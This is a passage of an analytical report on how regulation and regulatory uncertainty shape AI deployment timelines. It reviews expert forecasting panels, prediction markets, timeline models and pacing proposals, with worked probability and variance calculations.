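The second row is the remainder, and no published figure separates integration from training. Part of that remainder is also regulatory, because a maker has to collect evidence before it applies, though hospitals would want some of that evidence anyway. The division leaves out devices whose makers gave up before applying, and a device with no equivalent on the market would need longer.

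The FDA's 510(k) route has existed since 1976, so device makers know broadly what to expect. Political conflict over AI adds uncertainty mainly through newer rules, such as the EU's requirements for AI in medical devices, which legislators have postponed by a year. Even if the FDA approved every device on the day of application, American patients would probably still wait years for most of them.

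AI coding assistants offer a useful comparison because they do not need a regulator's approval. Bengio and colleagues report that these assistants took one to four years after release to become widespread among software developers, which overlaps with the three to five years for healthcare. The healthcare period starts at success in research rather than at release, so the difference between the two ranges does not measure the delay caused by regulation. But even an unregulated tool that people can install in minutes may take several years to spread through a profession.

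### Deterrence, trust and organisational change

People who study or lobby over AI adoption disagree about what holds it back. Many business groups blame regulation. ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* gives a survey estimate that delays cost small European and British technology firms an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year each. The association wants American lawmakers to avoid similar rules, so it has an interest in a high figure. The estimate also does not separate the cost of strict rules from the cost of unsettled ones.

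Others argue that clear rules speed up adoption because customers trust regulated products. In interviews for the October 2025 policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, companies mostly welcomed the AI Act and expected it to create common standards across Europe and strengthen public trust. The brief is good evidence that many companies do not simply want less regulation. It is weaker evidence about timing, because a company can approve of a law and still delay a product until it understands how to comply. Lee and colleagues also suggest that clearer sector-specific rules could encourage firms to adopt AI, but they did not test this.

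*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the AI Act, argues that some legal uncertainty is unavoidable and even useful, because abstract requirements get a practical meaning only when companies and regulators apply them to real systems. If so, a firm that waits for clarity depends on other firms not waiting. For example, if every hospital waited for a court to rule on liability for AI diagnosis before using it, no court would ever get a case. Supervised trials, which the AI Act calls regulatory sandboxes, are one way to avoid this deadlock, because they let the first firms learn what a rule means with less risk of a fine.

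A third view is that organisations change slowly regardless of the law. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They count regulation among the bottlenecks, although people sometimes cite their view to argue that regulation matters little. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not rank organisational change against regulation as a source of delay.

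Other evidence suggests that ordinary obstacles outweigh legal ones for most firms. Problems with technology, resources and organisation were the main obstacles in Chappidi and Singh's practitioner survey, and the European survey reported in Cyprus Mail identified skills shortages as an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues mention limited expertise and high integration costs at small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers.

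Canada offers a rough test of whether unsettled rules stop firms from planning to use AI. Its proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but Friesen (2026), in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, reports that the share of businesses planning to use AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. The lack of a settled law evidently did not prevent this growth, though it may have slowed it. Still, 52.7% of businesses had no plans to use AI. Most of them likely had reasons other than regulatory uncertainty, since a firm that was only waiting for a rule would probably have some plan for what to do afterwards.

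Legal concerns are likely to matter more in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can kill people and a manager may be held personally responsible. They are also likely to matter more for systems that make decisions than for those that draft text. An average across all firms would hide these differences, because most firms use AI for tasks that regulators seldom examine.

Legal and organisational delays can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a hospital needs two years to connect an AI system to its records and train its staff, and legislators need one year to settle the rules. If the hospital starts preparing at once, the dispute causes no delay. If it waits for the rules, patients get the system a year later. The managers in the 2019 experiment moved money from training to strategy when they read about regulation, which suggests that some would wait. A hospital that had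 put off training for this reason would then report a lack of skills in a survey, and its answer would count as evidence that regulation was not the problem.

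## Expert forecasts: when will governments restrict AI

A hospital or bank waiting for settled rules needs some idea of when governments will act, and several groups of forecasters have offered dates or probabilities. The largest group stopped collecting forecasts two days before the American government cut off two of Anthropic's models, but the cut-off did not qualify as a restriction under the terms of the group's question.

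### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run monthly surveys on AI since June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started with 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

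*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asks experts for either a probability or the dates by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an event, with a written explanation. It found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median expert's date therefore leaves out much of the disagreement and uncertainty.

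In the first three surveys, the public expected less AI progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. Superforecasters were usually close to the experts but sometimes differed on deployment. The median expert expected self-driving cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public's median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists hardly differed, though most of the questions were about technology rather than what governments would do.

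The panel's technology forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

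Forecasters who expect dangerous AI capabilities too late may not make the same error about regulation. If those capabilities prompt governments to act, they will also expect restrictions too late. But legislators can take years to agree even when models improve quickly, so someone who forecasts AI progress accurately could still be wrong about when laws will pass.

### An even chance by 2030

In its ninth survey, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

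These figures imply a hazard rate for each period, the yearly rate at which a first restriction arrives if none has come before. The rate is ln(a/b)/n, where a and b are the chances of no restriction by the start and end of the period, and n is the period's length in years. For 2029 and 2030, it is ln(0.75/0.50)/2, or about 0.20 per year.

| Period | Chance of a restriction by the end of the period | Hazard rate per year |
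|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to the end of 2028 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 2029 and 2030 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2031 to 2034 | 75% | 0.17 |

A rate of 0.20 means about an 18% chance of a first restriction in the coming year. The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant within each period and that "by 2028" means by the end of that year. If the experts instead meant the start of each year, the rates would be 0.19, 0.20 and 0.17, and the apparent jump after 2028 would disappear. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the jump to an event such as the November 2028 presidential election.

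The slight fall after 2030 could occur even if experts don't expect governments to lose interest. Suppose an expert expects governments' attitudes to stay the same, but thinks it equally likely that they are eager to act, with a rate of 0.40, or reluctant, with a rate of 0.05. Her overall rate starts at about 0.23. After five years without a restriction, she will think governments are probably reluctant, and her rate will have fallen to 0.10.

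Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to intervene. They saw Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger. Since August 2026, the article has let the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Forecasters who expected a late restriction argued that governments have less reason to act when companies withhold models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

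Both sides could cite OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26 as evidence. The administration wanted a say before the launch, as the first group would have predicted, but it got one by asking, which is closer to what the second group expected.

Experts in the same survey do not seem to expect governments to wait for a disaster before restricting AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031, far below the 50% chance of a restriction by 2030. Even if every such disaster immediately led to a restriction, at least 34 of those 50 percentage points would have to come from scenarios without such a disaster. This comparison is rough because the median expert may differ from question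 to question.

Experts also expect a restriction long before AI can do most professional work. In its eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Combining the two figures gives a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

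The definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so the forecast is partly about deployment. If a developer built such a system in 2035 and a government kept it off the market until 2040, AGI would count as arriving in 2040. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights do not rank regulation among the answers. Readers cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the wait the experts attribute to governments.

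### What did not count

The Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by letter on June 12, two days after the ninth survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction of an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models on June 9. If Commerce had sent the same letter on June 8, it would have stopped the launch, and the question might have resolved about four years earlier than the median forecast.

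It made little difference to a customer who wanted to use Fable 5 on June 15 whether the letter arrived before or after the launch. The forecast's resolution criterion, the exact test judges later use to decide whether the forecast came true, excluded the event that mattered most to users that month.

| Event | What it meant for users | Does it meet the panel's criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5, June 12 | All users lost the model for 19 days | No, Anthropic had already released it |
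| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 26 | The public waited 13 days | Disputable, because OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Siri AI held back in the EU | iPhone owners were still waiting in December | No, the dispute is about competition law and Apple made the decision |
| Licences for remote access to chips, November 19 | Some Chinese models may come out later | No, the rule limits computing power and not releases |

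The institute said it would watch GPT-5.6 and related models to see whether the government's actions met the criterion. That depends on whether a request counts as a restriction when the company does not feel free to refuse it. The forecast should resolve as yes only if the administration's framework is a licensing system in practice rather than voluntary, and the two sides of the political dispute disagree about which it is.

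The forecast can still be useful for the narrow question of whether governments will block launches in advance, and the June directive does not show that its 2030 median is wrong. But it is a mistake to use the forecast to estimate how often governments will interfere with frontier models in any way. Treating 0.12 as the yearly rate of all such interference would have implied about a 0.5% chance of any in the 16 days after the survey, and the government interfered twice in that period.

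A business planning to depend on a model could ask instead whether a government order, or a government request that the developer acknowledges, will cut off or delay public access to a leading model in its country for more than a week. Both June cases would probably count. The drawback is that whoever judges the forecasts would have to decide why each model was unavailable, and companies do not always give their reasons.

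A rule can also meet a forecast's criterion without lasting. In 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and AI specialists. The participants gave a 15% chance that the US would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting that October, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On a plain reading, the US met the criterion within months, but the federal requirement was no longer in force by 2026.

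Some events have no external test, so the panel decides by a vote of its members, as in the AGI question. This makes the answers easy to misread. In an early survey, the institute asked what share of panelists would later agree that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, as a reader noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

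*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists further weaknesses of expert surveys, including the wording of questions and the choice of experts. It suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The institute could ask its panel the release question again. If the median moved from 2030 to 2028, the events of June would be a likely reason, because the experts and the wording would be the same.

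### Forecasting platforms and markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens by a set date. A price of 20 cents corresponds roughly to a 20% chance. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probability estimates without trading. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

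That record covers questions of many kinds, and questions about AI law can have very few forecasters. An undated snapshot of the Metaculus question *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* shows 13 forecasters. They gave an 89% chance that the US would deny trained models to some entities, a 10% chance that it would deny them to 100 or more countries, and a chance of 5% or less to each version of a ban on everyone outside the US. The June 2026 directive came about five months after the question's deadline and covered every foreign national, which was close to the outcome the forecasters had thought least likely.

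Even if the directive had come in time, the judges would have had to decide whether using a model over the internet is a "transfer". Commerce's older opinions did not treat remote use of software as an export.

Questions about preemption would have similar problems, because President Trump's 2025 order threatens state AI laws without repealing any, and the FRONTIER Act would limit them in only three areas. If a contract on whether the federal government would "preempt state AI laws" by the end of 2027 didn't define the phrase, traders would be betting partly on how the judges interpreted it. A price of 40 cents might mean a 40% chance of a broad law, or a much higher chance of a narrow one that the judges might not count.

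The delay of the EU's AI Act shows how much a forecasting question's deadline can matter. The Council adopted the postponement on June 29, 2026, but it entered into force on July 27. A question that closed on June 30 could have resolved yes or no, depending on whether it was about adoption or legal effect. A question about a delay to "the AI Act" would have resolved yes, but that answer would have misled someone forecasting the release of a chatbot, because the duties for developers of general-purpose models kept their original dates.

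A prediction-market contract gives a probability for one deadline, so it takes several to forecast a date. If contracts on a federal law passing cost 10 cents for a deadline of the end of 2026 and 40 cents for the end of 2027, the prices imply a 30% chance that it will pass during 2027. If it has not passed by the start of that year, the chance rises to a third (0.30/0.90). A company could use these prices to decide how long to postpone a costly step, if the contracts had enough traders and described the law it was worried about.

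### What European experts wanted and expected

For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi in mid-2024. This is an anonymous survey in several rounds, meant to bring out experts' disagreements about policy. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy and got 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 people in total.

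Participants rated how probable and how desirable various policies were, each on a scale from 1 to 5. One policy was for the EU to set up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. Experts tended to consider such policies desirable but less probable. Anyone who treats experts' recommendations as forecasts will therefore expect some rules that the experts doubt will come.

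The participants also agreed that whether AI regulation stays relevant depends more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Missing technical standards later helped delay the EU's high-risk rules, which is consistent with this emphasis on implementation, although the experts had not said when such a problem might arise.

In a standard Delphi, organisers show participants the group's answers and let them revise their own. Ojanen and colleagues shared only general findings and let new people join in the second round. This reduced the pressure to conform, but also gave participants less chance to refine their estimates. Only two responses in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so the study provides little evidence of how developers expected to react.

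A rating of 4 for "likely" is also hard to use in a deployment forecast. One expert may mean 60% by it and another 90%, and without a date nobody can later check whether either was right. The method's strength is the explanations participants write, which forecasters can use to identify which stage of a law is likely to cause trouble before they estimate any probabilities.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

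Participants in the 2023 workshop made several conditional forecasts about AI policy, estimating how likely one event would be if another happened. They gave a 7% chance that by 2027 the US would restrict the interfaces through which software uses language models (APIs) so that AI agents could not use the models to improve themselves. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the restriction and 67% with it.

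The June 2026 directive also cut off access to two models, but it was not meant to prevent self-improvement, so it is not evidence that the 7% estimate was too low. On average, only five or six people answered each of the workshop's questions, and Metaculus warned against treating the results as authoritative.

On the participants' forecasts, most of the 23-percentage-point drop in risk associated with API restrictions would come from futures in which the US also adopted export controls on language models. The participants gave a 5% chance that the US would adopt both policies, and a 60% chance of self-improvement if it did. Their forecasts imply that five out of seven futures with API restrictions also have export controls. For the overall chance of self-improvement with API restrictions to be 67%, the chance with API restrictions alone would have to be about 85%.

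An outside event can also make a law seem to cause delays that it doesn't cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident next year. After an accident, Congress would have a 60% chance of passing a strict law, and developers would have a 70% chance of postponing their next models, with or without the law. Without an accident, the chances would be 10% for the law and 20% for the postponement. Correct conditional forecasts would then give a 50% chance of postponement if the law passes and 25% if it doesn't, even though the law has no effect.

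Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates this point with an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after a Democratic victory does not show that the Democrats caused it. He proposes holding other circumstances fixed. In the accident example, a forecaster would compare futures with and without the law twice, once assuming an accident and once assuming none, and would find no difference either time.

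People quickly tire of forecasting under every combination of circumstances, because ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander thinks AI forecasters could work through them all. The best ones now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional ones. The institute has since begun to use AI for conditional questions anyway, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) mentions preliminary forecasts of catastrophic risk under different policy scenarios.

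Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. To get around this, the institute is testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Researchers can't replay decisions in Congress this way, so good results in the game would be only indirect evidence of how accurately AI forecasters can predict AI law.

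Conditional forecasts are also useful when they do not identify a cause. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build networks of linked questions about AI risk to find the questions whose answers would be most informative. A similar network for regulation might start with whether the Commission uses its Article 93 powers by the end of 2027. If it did, the estimated chance of later restrictions could rise considerably, even if the first case only showed how willing the Commission was to act and did not cause the later ones.

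The workshop's participants gave a 30% chance that the US would limit the computing power used in training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that after a shock, people would support policies that had seemed too extreme. This is plausible, but they defined a moderate catastrophe by whether a senior official of a major power publicly expressed concern about it. A government worried enough to make such a statement would be more likely to regulate anyway. The US had adopted no such limit by the end of 2025, but both forecasts made that the more likely outcome, so it is little reason to prefer one over the other.

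More recently, the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate how likely deliberate slowing is to delay AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They estimated a 19% chance that deliberate slowing of any kind, including voluntary steps by companies, would cause a delay of at least a year. Oscar reported the results in December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

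The forecasters split into two groups on whether the US government would order a delay of at least one month. Four put the probability at 25% to 30% and four at 55% to 70%, so an average of around 45% would represent none of their views. The lower group tended to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act. The early group on the expert panel, by contrast, thought that more dangerous models would lead to earlier restrictions. Both effects could be real, and a forecaster has to decide which is stronger before combining a forecast of AI capabilities with one of regulation.

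The Swift Centre's forecasters thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI, but less able to cause a long delay. They also disagreed about how fast China would catch up if the US slowed down alone. That disagreement explains much of the spread in their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years, which ranged from 17% to 80%.

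A question about the length of the delay would cover an order, a request or a withdrawal after launch, since each can postpone a system's arrival. But to settle it, judges would have to estimate when the system would have arrived if nobody had slowed it down. The expert panel's question about initial releases is much easier to settle, though it leaves out cases like Fable 5.

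## Timeline models: how regulation is put into the numbers

To plan for AI, a hospital or bank needs an estimated deployment date, which combines a forecast of the technology with the chance that some government will restrict an AI launch by 2030. Modellers have dealt with regulation in four ways. Some leave it out, some multiply their forecast probability by the probability that regulation does not derail AI, some add a delay between the date AI becomes capable and the date it is deployed, and some write a scenario in which governments deliberately slow AI. This choice can change the forecast deployment date by several years, even if the modellers agree about the politics.

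### Forecasts that assume no interference

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, published its AI Futures Model on December 31, 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

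The forecasters gave only technical reasons. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete had kept growing quickly, so they cut their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. The forecasters did not cite the Defense Department's break with Anthropic, which had happened in the meantime.

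For months it was unclear whether the model's dates allowed for government action. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. In August 2026 the forecasters resolved this by making all their dates conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. This is a sensible way to forecast a capability, because readers can add their own view of politics. It misleads only if someone quotes the median as the date when the milestone will arrive.

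Leaving policy out of a model probably has little effect on its forecast of when a capability will arrive. The Swift Centre's forecasters put the chance of a deliberate delay at 19%. Including a three-year delay at that probability would move the expected date back by about seven months and increase a standard deviation of two years to 2.3. An Automated Coder also works inside the company that built it, so it needs no customers and usually no approval. Policy can still restrict internal use, however. The Commerce Department's June directive barred Anthropic's own foreign staff from using the company's newest models.

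Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) offers more ways to represent policy. The model links investment in chips and research to the share of work tasks that AI can do, and that share to economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in order to maximise people's consumption over time. The standard version includes no regulator, but users can change settings that could represent the effects of regulation.

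| Setting in GATE | What it does | Dispute it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Limits how capable new models become | A pause or limit on frontier training |
| Tax on hardware | Makes computing power more expensive | Export controls on chips |
| Higher adjustment costs | Makes it more expensive to add capacity quickly | Data center moratoria and slow permits |
| Gap between private and social returns to research | Reduces investment in AI research | Developers who hold back because they fear future rules |

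Epoch AI itself proposes using the cap and the tax to represent policy, and the research setting to represent research taxes and subsidies. Adjustment costs are a looser match for data center disputes, but they fit the evidence that refusing a site usually delays a developer more than it reduces the developer's capacity.

All four settings act on computing power or research, before anyone releases a product. GATE has no setting for laws on how AI is used, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions, the EU's high-risk rules, or a ban on AI representing clients in court even if it could do so well. Epoch AI mentions rules that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges as a possible addition to future versions.

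In the standard version, the planner also knows the future, so any tax or cap is known in advance. Epoch AI offers an optional version with uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to automate work, and expects that uncertainty to reduce investment, much as Bernanke's theory would predict. Neither version includes uncertainty about whether a tax will pass. A user could run the model with and without the tax and weight the results by the chance of each, but this would miss the firms that wait to see whether the tax passes. Because the planner has no competitors, the model also cannot show a developer rushing to launch before a rival.

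### One probability among ten

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the forecasters Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give regulation an explicit probability. They entered the essay in a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is a deployment forecast because it counts AI only if it is in use at scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that all had to go right and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had gone right.

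Five of the ten conditions were technical: suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a massive expansion of chip and power production (46%). The other five were avoiding derailment from human regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself, such as an advanced system that warns people to slow down (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%). The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

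Regulation hardly affects that answer. Removing it raises the product to only 0.57%, and removing all five derailments raises it to about 1.1%, because the technical factors make success very unlikely. But the same 70% changes the answer much more for someone optimistic about the technology. If the five technical steps had a joint probability of 50%, the final answer would be 19% with the regulation factor and 27% without it. AI has improved faster since 2023 than most forecasters expected, so the regulation estimate deserves more scrutiny now.

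Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct even if the factors are correlated, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insist that theirs do. They expected the odds of regulation to "rise massively" as AGI came closer, because people would fear for their jobs and governments for national security. Their 70% therefore already includes some backlash against progress.

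It is less clear whether they allowed for links between the derailments. They based both the regulation and the war estimates on progress towards AGI, but neither on the other. If the two were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 49%. With a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if international tension led to both export controls and war, it would be about 60%. With a correlation of −0.4, as might happen if a treaty to slow AI also kept the peace, it would be about 41%. In either case, the final estimate would still be between 0.3% and 0.5%.

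A more serious weakness of a list of necessary steps is that it doesn't allow for good luck in one step making up for bad luck in another. Suppose a project has five stages, each equally likely to run shorter or longer than average. All five will run short in only one project in 32, but the project will finish early about half the time. Similarly, a breakthrough in algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that was ready by 2032 could be banned for nine years and still be in use by 2043.

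The regulation factor therefore depends heavily on the deadline. A law that delayed AGI from 2032 to 2041 would not count as a derailment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if AGI arrived by the deadline, it would arrive near the end of the period, and they advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially. If the 30% risk of derailment by regulation were spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about 9% for the first five years and 16% for the first ten. But that adjustment is hard to reconcile with their view that regulation becomes more likely as AGI approaches, because faster progress would also cause alarm sooner.

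### A separate lag for adoption

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AI technology and its adoption separately. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. He attributes much of the chance of a gap longer than three years, and almost all of the chance of one longer than ten, to regulation.

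This gives regulation a far larger role than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. If "much" means half and "almost all" means nine-tenths, without regulation, the chance of a gap longer than three years would fall from 75% to about 38%, and the chance of one longer than ten years from 50% to 5%. The median gap would shrink from ten years to less than three.

Alexander, however, bases his ten-year median on the spread of personal computers, which he estimates took about 20 years from the point when they became invaluable for most jobs. He notes that AI has so far spread faster. But computers needed no regulator's approval, which suggests that slow organisations alone can cause a gap of more than ten years. His answer is that AGI could organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire an IT department, whereas AGI could connect itself to the company's systems and plan the staff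 training. If he is right, most of the ordinary delays will disappear and the legal ones will remain. Slow adoption in hospitals and utilities is weak evidence either way, because the AI involved could not install itself.

His figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.10 a year for the first three years of the gap and 0.06 for the next seven. The rate may fall because longer waits are more likely to be due to strict rules, and the expert panel's rate may fall for the same reason.

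The gap ends when AI does half of all knowledge work, so rules for a few professions could not keep it open by themselves. If the law barred AI from a third of that work, AI would still reach half by doing three-quarters of the rest. A gap of more than ten years would therefore require either broad restrictions, such as a liability rule that deterred most employers from using AI, or narrow restrictions combined with slow adoption elsewhere.

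Alexander expects AI's success in unregulated jobs to persuade regulators to allow it in other jobs, and points out that even Waymo's regulatory delay was only about five years. The robotaxi disputes support this view where officials mainly care about safety, but not where they are protecting drivers' livelihoods.

Simply adding his median gap to his median capability date would also be a mistake. He gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs will exist by 2034, so the sum would be 2044. But in the future he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. His medians are consistent with this scenario because a small chance of very long delays makes the median later than the most likely date.

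### Slowing down on purpose

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, treats delay as the goal. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments slow its development and it arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and reveal almost everything except their models' weights.

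The scenario is offered as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander asks what it would take for the arrival of advanced AI to rank among America's finest hours. The ten-year delay is therefore a proposal, and a forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that the two governments would agree to it to get the expected delay. If that chance were 10%, the expected delay would be one year, with a standard deviation of three. Kokotajlo told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen.

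One reader commented under the announcement that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will share the AI safety community's view by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility that the government takes over the AI companies. A critique also titled *AI 2040* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. If the two governments have not agreed how to decide when a stronger model is safe, nobody can predict whether the wait will last five years or twenty.

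The plan would delay superintelligence much more than it would delay the use of other AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would take over office work early in this scenario, even though the most advanced systems would be delayed by ten years.

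In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considered what the United States could do alone. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The paper sets out four options, some easier to model than others.

| Option | What it would require | What a forecaster would have to estimate |
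|---|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | When it starts and ends |
| Minimum shares of computing power | For example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | When it starts and how large the shares are |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, may help | When it starts and how old the models must be |
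| Limit on risk | For example, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | How assessors will judge models that do not exist yet |

The group considers the risk limit the ideal system if the government can run it well, but this system is also the hardest to forecast. The group acknowledges that assessments would be subjective and that a malicious government could use them to punish a company. Developers would probably take that danger seriously after Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

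The minimum shares would leave only 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. But reserving 70% for customers would probably make existing models cheaper and easier to get. The rule could therefore delay more capable AI while speeding up the deployment of existing AI. A timeline model with a single regulatory delay cannot represent both effects.

By one estimate, American rules alone could delay AI by at most about a year. Chinese developers are four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. An international agreement could delay AI by years or even decades. So the length of the delay depends more on whether China joins an agreement than on which option Congress or the president chooses.

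The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start once AI reaches roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. If governments followed that advice, faster progress would bring stricter rules sooner.

### When progress provokes regulation

This feedback can change a deployment forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability in 2029, with a standard deviation of two years. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance of a light rule that delays deployment by one year and a 40% chance of a strict rule that delays it by six. The average delay is three years (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6), so the expected deployment date is 2032. The variance of the delay, which is the square of its standard deviation, is six (0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 3²).

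The deployment date is the capability date C plus the regulatory delay R. The variance of the sum is

Var(C + R) = Var(C) + Var(R) + 2ρσ(C)σ(R)

where σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between C and R. If the two are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 4 + 6 = 10, for a standard deviation of about 3.2 years. Regulation supplies 60% of the variance. If legislators settled on one of the two rules tomorrow, the standard deviation would fall to two years, whichever rule they chose.

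If faster progress provokes stricter rules, an early capability date tends to come with a long delay, so the correlation is negative. With a correlation of −0.5, the last term is about −4.9 and the total variance is only about 5.1, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3 years. The table shows why the variance is so low, assuming the expected delay changes steadily with the capability date.

| Capability arrives | Chance of the strict rule | Expected delay | Expected deployment |
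|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 64% | 4.2 years | Early 2031 |
| 2029 | 40% | 3.0 years | 2032 |
| 2031 | 16% | 1.8 years | Late 2032 |

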